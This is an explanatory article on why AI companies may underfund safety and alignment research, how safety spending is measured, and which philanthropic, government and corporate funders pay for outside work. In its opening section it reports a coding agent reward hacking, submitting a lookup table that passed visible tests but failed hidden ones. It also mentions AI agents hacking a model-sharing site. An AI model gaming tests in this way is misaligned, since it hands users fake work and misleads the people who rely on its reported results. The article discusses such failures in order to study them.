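# Paying for AI alignment research and giving AI companies economic reasons to spend more on safety

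## Why AI safety may receive too little money

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. AI companies, philanthropic donors and governments all pay for it. Since at least 2019, AI policy researchers have argued that the companies training the most capable models have too little financial reason to spend on it, because an accident could hurt many people outside the company and rivals could use the results without paying for them. This is a standard economic argument, but how strong it is for AI depends on quantities that can't be derived from theory.

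### What alignment research studies

For example, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested several coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, on 30 programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification and tests that the agent could run while it worked. The researchers hid a second set of tests from the agents. These tests added no requirements but combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time.

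One task was to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can execute. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The automated search that chose between attempts dropped the genuine compiler because its visible score was lower.

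Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system scores well on the measure people gave it but doesn't do what they wanted. Outright cheating of this kind was rare in the experiments. More often, an agent built features that worked individually but not in combination. Stronger models showed smaller gaps between the two sets of tests, but the gap never reached zero. It tended to widen as programs grew longer, which is also when people are least able to read all the code. Writing more visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. Doing so cut it from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

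Alignment researchers look for training and checking methods that close such gaps. Safety research includes alignment, along with testing, monitoring, security and preventing misuse. Stopping a criminal from using a coding agent to write malware is safety research but mostly not alignment research, since the agent might be doing exactly what its user intends. Capability research aims to make models better at tasks such as writing a faster compiler or a longer program.

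Alignment research overlaps with capability research. A coding agent that builds a real compiler instead of a fake one is both better aligned and a better product. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures advance capabilities and others need advanced capabilities to work. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fund some safety work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of false statements that language models present as fact. These errors annoy customers and slow adoption, so a developer that eliminated them would win business, and Trout expects companies to spend heavily on the problem without outside pressure. Work on rare catastrophes brings no comparable reward, because customers seldom see the benefit.

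### Who can pay, and how to get more spent

AI developers fund safety research inside their own companies, philanthropists make grants, and governments award grants and run research institutes. There are three ways to increase the total. Donors or governments can give money directly to researchers. Governments, insurers or large customers can change developers' financial incentives so that a developer concerned only with profit would choose to spend more on safety. Or governments can require the spending, or require a result that developers can achieve only by spending.

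Whether AI companies need more economic reasons to spend on safety depends on the incentives they already have. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes three sources of incentive for companies to make products safe: market forces, liability law and regulation. If markets worked well and both companies and customers knew exactly how much harm to expect from a product, companies would invest the right amount in safety, because customers would pay less for a dangerous product or refuse to buy it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model for themselves. Better information would not fully solve the problem, since even a perfectly informed customer may ignore harm to other people.

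### Who bears the harm, and who can use the knowledge

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, describes it as a case where prices do not fully capture costs. Askell and colleagues illustrate the idea with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. Volkswagen can charge more for a car if drivers want it to be safe, but the price does not reflect pedestrians' wish for safety unless a court or regulator intervenes.

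A public good is something that many people can use at once and from which it is hard to exclude those who do not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for it, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. A published safety method has both properties, because one developer's use of it does not leave less for others and nobody can take it back after publication. Before publication, its inventor can keep the method secret or sell access, and economists would then class it as a club good, the category in which Blomquist and colleagues put satellite networks and academic journals.

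AI developers may underinvest in safety for two separate reasons. One is an externality, meaning that other people bear much of the harm a developer causes. The other is that safety research can be a public good, which rivals can use without paying for it. (Economists often call this free use an externality too, a beneficial one.) A developer whose safeguard fits only its own model, so that nobody could copy it, might still underinvest because strangers would suffer most of the damage. A developer that has to pay for every accident it causes might still hold back, hoping that a rival will do the research first. Making developers pay for harm therefore addresses the first problem but leaves much of the second in place, while grants for open research address the second but do little to make a developer careful with its own products.

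### A $50 million decision

Suppose a developer's new system has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million research project would cut that chance to 1%. The expected benefit to society is

(2% − 1%) × $10 billion = $100 million,

twice the cost. Now suppose that the developer would bear a tenth of the harm itself, through damages, lost customers and repairs, while the rest would fall on other people. Its own expected gain is $10 million. A company that cared only about profit would not spend $50 million to gain $10 million, so the project does not happen. The developer would go ahead only if it expected to bear more than half of the harm.

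The project is worth more to society if rivals can copy the method for free. If there are four rivals, each with a separate system carrying the same 2% risk, and the method works equally well for all, the project's value to society rises fivefold to $500 million. The developer that pays for it still gains $10 million, so it has no more reason to fund the research than before.

| Share of its own system's harm that the developer bears | Can four rivals copy the method? | Value to society | Value to the developer that pays | Does it spend $50 million? |
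|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | No | $100 million | $10 million | No |
| All | No | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| One tenth | Yes, free | $500 million | $10 million | No |
| All | Yes, free | $500 million | $100 million | Yes, unless it expects a rival to pay first |

The last row shows why holding developers fully responsible is not always enough. Each of the five would rather get the method for free than pay for it, so each has some reason to wait for another to fund it. If the research cost $150 million, it would still be worth more than three times that to society, yet no single developer would fund it, because none would gain more than $100 million. If all five split the bill at $30 million each, each would come out $70 million ahead, but they would need an agreement to do so. Otherwise, the research would need an outside funder.

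The developer could also charge its rivals for the method, but there is little room for this to work. If every company bears a tenth of the harm, each rival would pay at most $10 million for a licence. Four licences plus the developer's own gain would then come to $50 million at most, which only just covers the cost. Any rival that refused to pay would keep running the riskier system.

A developer does have some incentive to make its rivals safer, because their accidents can hurt it too. Trout recalls that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators realised that they shared a single reputation and began to police one another. Suppose that an accident at any one rival would cost the developer $200 million in lost trust and tighter rules. Halving that rival's 2% risk is then worth $2 million to the developer, or $8 million across all four rivals.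 This gives the developer a reason to share a safety method once it exists, but it only raises the total gain from $10 million to $18 million, still far below the cost of inventing the method.

These figures are invented, and real developers have no such figures. Nobody can measure a fall in catastrophic risk from 2% to 1%, and a company unsure whether a project would work has one more reason to spend its money elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the developer cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption but say they do not find it plausible. Companies consist of people, many of whom care how their products affect others, and these motives mostly make companies more cautious. They therefore present the profit-only company as something like a worst case.

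### How the case looks for AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses AI to make sexual imagery of a real person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product. They add that it is unclear how far existing liability law applies to AI developers, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats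 this competitive pressure as an externality, because a company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss the research and preparation that would help society withstand AI-related shocks. The benefits are spread so widely that no one party has much reason to pay for this work, and developers at present "only internalise some of the potential cost" of the risks. Bengio and colleagues say only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch, and they do not estimate its size.

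The theory does not always predict too little spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies using it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency bears the loss, so each agency invests in making its own version safer. Competition generally drives the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, since part of what one gains comes from its rivals' sales. The developer, however, may invest too little, because its safety work makes the model more valuable to every agency but it recovers only part of that value in the fees it negotiates. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It suggests that underinvestment is most likely at the developer, whose work would protect everyone downstream.

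How far the general argument holds depends partly on the share of the harm that developers bear themselves. In the worked example, the result depended on whether that share was above or below half. The real share surely varies with the type of harm. It may be high when a chatbot misleads a paying customer and very low when a model helps someone start an epidemic. It also depends on how strongly customers and investors punish unsafe products, what courts would award, and whether the company could pay.

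Companies may also underfund safety research because others can benefit from the knowledge it produces. Trout notes that economists find more of this spillover from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds, and infers that exploratory safety research, with its large upfront costs, is probably undersupplied. Developers have put a great deal of work into refining established methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. This fits the theory, since a company can profit more easily from refining its own product than from a new scientific idea.

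Few studies have directly measured how much of the harm AI developers risk would fall on the developers themselves, or how much of their safety research reaches competitors. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of studies of safety investment in the AI market and based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other industries. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority, but the survey measured opinion rather than a shortfall in spending. If developers bore most of the harm they risk, and little of their research reached competitors, they would already have good reason to pay for safety research themselves, and a grant for the same work would mostly replace money they were going to spend anyway.

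## What counts as safety spending, and how much AI companies spend

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that safety research took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week in July. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. Anthropic used a strict rule about which work to include, and a looser rule would have given a higher figure. Whether developers spend enough on safety therefore depends partly on what counts as safety spending.

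### Which work counts

Safety spending, in the broad sense, is the money, staff time and compute a developer devotes to safety research, including alignment research. The safety share is the fraction of some total that goes to this work, such as 6% of research compute or 6% of research staff.

Safety spending is hard to measure because some projects improve both safety and capability. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research and development: $60 million on projects that only improve safety, $700 million on projects that only improve capability, and $240 million on projects that do both. For the same work, the safety share of this spending is 30% if the accountants include every project with a safety benefit, 6% if they exclude anything that also improves capability, and 18% if they credit half the cost of each mixed project to safety.

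Real projects often serve both public safety and commercial interests. Even training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does both. A model that won't explain how to make a nerve agent protects people who may never use it, but the same training also teaches the model not to swear at a bank's customers, which mostly protects the bank and the developer's brand.

Spending to make an agent reliable for paying customers is harder to classify. For example, stopping an agent like Codex from submitting a fake compiler is both alignment research and ordinary product development.

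Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards. Guarding the weights therefore protects the public from misuse, but the developer is also protecting an expensive asset, as any company would.

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. Suppose some of them, while looking for signs of deception, discover that part of the network does nothing useful and that removing it makes training 5% cheaper. They meant to do safety research, but their work also helps their employer build its next model faster.

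| Work | Does it fit the broad definition? | Does it count under a rule that excludes work with capability benefits? | Would a developer that cared only about profit pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Mostly | In part, to avoid scandals and lawsuits |
| Making an agent reliable for customers | Yes, where it makes the agent do what users intend | No | Yes |
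| Protecting model weights from theft | Yes | Yes | Largely, to protect its own asset |
| Interpretability work that also speeds up training | Yes | No | In part, for the cheaper training |

The last column matters most for deciding whether developers need stronger incentives. A company could have a high safety share made up entirely of reliability and security work it would have paid for anyway, and still do almost nothing about harm to strangers. This column is also the hardest to fill in from a company's accounts, because they don't show what the company would have bought under other conditions.

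Recent proposals for classifying AI work use the strict rule. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather classify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. Both proposals aim to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that goes into it, and a strict rule suits that purpose. It works less well as a measure of safety effort, because it gives a developer no credit for safety work that also improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for restraining large training runs, but a lot of safety research needs little compute.

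### Capability spillover, safetywashing and relabelling

Some economists and AI researchers worry about capability spillover from mixed projects, which is the extent to which safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a lot of spillover because people tend to prefer a smarter model's answers. Spillover makes companies more willing to pay for the research, but it also means that donors or governments that fund it may speed up AI progress and some of the dangers that come with it.

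In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how closely safety and capability scores move together. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves other properties of a model. For example, a company might train a larger model, see its score on a "safety" test rise along with all its other scores, and announce progress on safety.

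The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and the researchers used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

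Two of the benchmarks tested alignment with human preferences. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models, it was 62.1%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these alignment tests were about as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests were. A model's training compute correlated with its scores about as strongly, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

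These numbers describe models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which newer systems have long since surpassed. Even in 2024, they were not enough to show that alignment work was useless. Developers with the most compute may also have done the most safety training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if that training caused much of the improvement in safety. Both benchmarks also measured whether people, or a model imitating them, liked an answer, not whether an agent cheats when nobody is checking. Ren and colleagues similarly noted that if the dangerous failures persist as models improve, these benchmarks do not capture them.

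Newer evidence suggests that making models more capable solves only part of the alignment problem. In coding experiments by Zhao and colleagues, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but the gap didn't close. A developer could therefore report real improvement on such a test just by training a more capable model, while the failures that needed dedicated safety research remained.

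Companies can also relabel existing work as safety work to meet a target or win a subsidy. The developer in the example above could raise its safety share from 6% to 30% by moving its mixed projects into the safety budget, without hiring anyone or starting a new experiment. It has little reason to do this unless something depends on the share, such as a tax credit or a legal minimum.

Westover and Sheffield therefore want a definition that still works when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape it. They reject counting everything an AI company does as capability research. That would leave nothing to reframe, but it would also give companies no room to use compute for safety instead. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can misclassify projects without explicit deception. A manager who sincerely believes that a more reliable agent is safer will label reliability work as safety,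 and the safety total will drift upwards. They suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 supposedly non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to compute, so that outsiders can judge the labels.

### Anthropic's 6% estimate

Compute is the measure for which Anthropic has provided a number. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, proposes tracking how a developer allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic included compute because its allocation shows where a developer is concentrating its efforts and because the company considers it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

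Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that advanced both safety and capability, as well as compute for its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. The company also says that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly reflect its total effort on safety.

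Anthropic gave a second figure, in which safety accounts for about 12% of the compute used for AI research done by AI itself. Large training runs may explain the difference, since they use a great deal of compute in the wider total and few safety projects need that much.

A company's safety share also depends on the total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 21% for serving customers, with the rest idle. If all of the "other research" is safety research, the safety share is 5.9% of research compute but only 4% of all compute. Adding the classifiers brings it to 8% of all compute. A newspaper could accurately report any of these as the company's safety share. The true figure might also be lower than all of them, because "other research"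 covers any research that doesn't improve capabilities, which can include routine product work.

One week is a short sample. Suppose a developer normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety. If a training run that uses 40 units a week ends, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% the following week, even though the safety team's work hasn't changed. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and accepts that comparisons between companies would need a common method and independent verification. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its data so they can monitor the figures.

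### Money and staff

Money is the most natural measure, since it can cover salaries, compute and outside contracts together. The trade publication R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than the ongoing research spending of drug companies such as Merck and Pfizer. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include much besides safety, and an accountant would have to classify every project that combines safety with other work to calculate a safety budget.

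Spending totals also don't measure what the money achieves. A security team may spend heavily on guards and locked-down hardware without producing any new knowledge, while three researchers with a modest compute budget might develop a method that every developer can use. A developer that found a cheaper way to run the same safety tests would spend less and so appear to care less about safety.

Counting staff avoids some of these problems, because people are scarce and companies assign them to work they consider worth doing. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred people. Olson describes investment in safety roles as negligible compared with the money spent making the systems more powerful.

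The comparison partly reflects how expensive chips are. Suppose a developer has 3,000 researchers, of whom 300 work on safety at a cost of $1 million each per year. Those 300 are 10% of the research staff, but their combined cost of $300 million is less than 1% of a $40 billion compute bill, which is about Anthropic's third-quarter spending annualized. The company could seem almost indifferent to safety or fairly committed to it, depending on which percentage a reader saw.

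Counting safety staff by job title also misses an engineer on a product team who spends one day a week testing for misuse, and includes someone on the safety team who mostly improves reliability. Headcounts are becoming a poorer guide to how much research a company does, because AI now does so much of it. IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. A safety team of 50 people with thousands of agents may do far more than a team of 200 without them, so comparing the two would also require knowing how much compute each has.

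### What developers publish

Publications have the advantage that anyone can count them. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covered 59posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which began in 2023. Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title the probability that the item concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Items with a safety probability above 50% counted as safety research. Finke then used a regression to estimate how the safety share of each company's publications had changed over time.

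OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, while Anthropic's was clearly falling. Anthropic's decline surprised Finke because the company has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. But the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the study gives little basis for ranking them.

Finke acknowledged several weaknesses in the study. It gives a minor blog post the same weight as a major paper. OpenAI appears to be more selective than Anthropic about what it puts on its blog, and an index of papers isn't directly comparable to a company's front page. Anthropic's decline might also mean only that its product teams had started publishing more.

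To see how large that last effect could be, suppose a company runs 100 projects a year, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 papers on safety and 8 on capabilities. Safety makes up 10% of its projects but 50% of its publications. The next year, the company runs the same mix of projects but launches several popular products, and it publishes 24 capability posts alongside 8 safety papers. Safety's share of publications falls to 25%, and to an outside observer the company seems to be losing interest in safety.

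Readers raised more serious problems when Finke cross-posted the study to a discussion forum. One pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety posts, so Anthropic's safety share was too low. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes its safety share look smaller than it is for the research that matters most.

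The same commenter argued that no collection of public documents could answer the question, because developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. Finke had expected them to publish successful results after perhaps six months, but the commenter replied that this seldom happens. If so, counting publications will usually overstate the safety share, since companies release much of their safety work and keep most of their capability work secret. The size of the error depends on how much they keep secret, which outsiders can't see. The error also varies between companies and over time, so publication counts could give a false trend as well as the wrong share.

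### A rough figure in dollars

As a crude estimate, 6% would be $600 million a quarter if all of Anthropic's $10 billion in quarterly compute and infrastructure spending went to research and the measured week was typical. Some of the $10 billion serves customers, so the real figure must be lower. The safety portion would be $300 million if half went to research and $150 million if a quarter did.

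A second estimate starts from research spending. R&D World's figure for the first half of 2026 works out to about $4.9 billion a quarter, and 6% of that is roughly $290 million. This assumes that safety's share of spending is the same as its share of compute. Its share of spending may well be higher, since salaries probably make up more of the cost of safety research than of large training runs. Both estimates come to hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter for safety research under Anthropic's strict definition. Classifiers and mixed projects would add an unknown amount.

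The 6% may not hold for other developers. Finke's study covers OpenAI and Google DeepMind but measures only publications, and it leaves out Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment, but the pledge does not show how much it went on to use. Olson's figure of a few hundred people indicates the scale of staffing, but we would need to know how much compute each person uses to convert it into a share of compute.

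These figures also don't show whether developers are becoming more or less committed to safety. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic could halve safety's share of its compute over a year and still double its spending on safety compute. To establish a trend, a developer would have to repeat the measurement under the same rules, and someone outside the company would have to check that work had not moved between categories. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing its numbers, but so far it has released an estimate for only one week.

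## Who pays for alignment research outside the companies

A few wealthy donors seem to supply most of the money for alignment research outside AI companies. Governments and the companies contribute smaller amounts. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, accounted for about 70% of the AI safety money that the main outside funders reported for 2025. Its share is probably falling as new donors arrive, but many of them own stock in the companies whose models the researchers study.

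### What makes funding independent

Funding is independent if no AI developer can choose who receives it or cut it off. A research group can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others.

A group that a developer doesn't pay is independent of that developer's budget, but it may still depend on the developer's share price. A university lab with a grant from OpenAI depends on OpenAI's budget, because OpenAI might not renew the grant. A charity funded by donations from Anthropic employees takes nothing from Anthropic's budget, but its income would probably fall if Anthropic's share price did.

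Researchers may also depend on a developer for access and goodwill. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. Redwood therefore didn't need OpenAI's money, but it needed the company's cooperation to see what had happened. Researchers who rely on such invitations have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whoever pays their salaries.

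### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and helping new organisations start). It was on course to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

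Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, which runs a website for funding charitable projects. Many of its figures are best guesses from public statements. The larger funders include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation direct other donors' money. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit whose causes include AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and this year began doing so for Moskovitz too. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academics.

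The table gives the position on 1 November 2026, except that Coefficient's figures are its own from September.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Commitments expected by the end of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate, including work other than AI model safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $200 million | A target on a web page that Longview has since removed |
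| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | A plan covering all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | About $100 million | A plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $63 million | Recommendations from its main round only |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |

Manifund's figures for all 13 funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Anthropic's safety research may cost about $1.2 billion a year under the company's strict definition. The funders' totals also cover policy work, career training and some protection against pandemics and hacking, so outside researchers working on alignment may have less to spend than Anthropic's safety teams alone.

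### Promises, recommendations and payments

These totals mix money at different stages. A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. For example, Coefficient's $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three years, or about $23 million a year. If Coefficient counts such grants in full in the year it commits them, its grantees will receive much less than $1 billion in 2026.

A recommendation is an adviser's proposal, and the donor may not carry it out in full. SFF first announced $64.6 million in recommendations for its main 2026 round and later revised the total to $63.1 million. In October it withdrew one researcher's grant because of his public statements. It had already paid him an earlier grant.

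By late September the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and approved agreements worth more than $750 million, but had paid out just under $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* divides this programme into biological threats, cyber threats, the effect of AI on young people, and AI model safety. By November the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants, so outsiders couldn't tell how much would go to alignment.

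Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding for 2025 has three different totals, depending on what is counted. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. Adding security and field-building brings the total to $351 million. Manifund added up two public lists of grants and got $409 million, but the lists also seem to include policy work and other catastrophic risks. The total for one list fell by $12 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. Neither list includes this year's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

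Adding up totals from different organisations can also count the same money twice. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers for 2025 included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund, which several developers set up together. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to the funders' totals would count most of it twice. Schmidt Sciences has also given money to the AI Safety Fund, so a dollar that passed from Schmidt Sciences through that fund to FAR.AI could appear in three organisations' totals. Manifund warns of similar overlaps in its own list but doesn't expect them to change the overall picture much.

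### Public money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. In one project, economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, including systems designed to forget some of what they have seen. In another, researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict.

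Only part of this money is public. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project, as do Canadian and Australian government bodies and several charities, but it hasn't published what each of them gave.

Canada's contribution is small. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Four projects will each receive $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. One of them aims to estimate the probability of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them.

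Two US government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run a programme called AI Forge that pays universities to study how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them reliable. Manifund puts awards in the current cycle at about $1.5 million each for one year, which is generous for a university lab.

Governments still give much less than the largest philanthropists. In August 2026, Coefficient committed nearly ten times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that government AI safety institutes had found it hard to keep staff. His account fits the spending figures, though he has an interest in arguing for philanthropy.

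### What companies give to outsiders

Companies give outside researchers far less than they spend on their own safety teams. OpenAI's US$7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project is one of the larger cash gifts. OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any one developer's plans, and that their work would be especially useful if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects the Alignment Project selects.

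The AI Safety Fund was set up in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic donors. It totaled a little over $10 million. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than three hours. Eleven grantees shared more than $5 million in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow, urgent problems. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

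In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised compute that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's entire fund. But researchers can't pay salaries with donated compute, and it may cost Nvidia much less than its market price. It would be most useful to a group that already has staff but can't afford large experiments.

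### Does money from AI companies compromise research?

Some critics expect outside researchers to go easy on AI companies if the companies' owners pay for the research. They predict that AI shareholders will supply much of the money. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund.

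Much of this money may go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But even 1% of the co-founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. This makes the prediction plausible, though most of the money hasn't arrived.

The argument also assumes that owning AI shares affects what a donor wants to fund. Suppose a donor plans to give away $10 billion in shares and thinks a proposed safety law would cut the share price by 2%. The law would leave the donor with $200 million less to give, so even an unselfish donor might hesitate to pay for a $1 million campaign supporting it. The donor could still decide that preventing a catastrophe was worth far more than $200 million, and many Anthropic employees take that risk seriously. The donor would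 have no financial reason to avoid funding research on why coding agents cheat, since a solution would improve the product. The conflict of interest is therefore stronger for policy campaigns, audits and investigations of accidents than for most technical alignment research.

The evidence so far that donors act on such motives is mostly accusations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The claim is hard to test, because a funder that sincerely thought the campaign was ineffective would also refuse. Some rich technology donors do fund efforts to restrict AI. Tallinn's priorities for SFF, for example, include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

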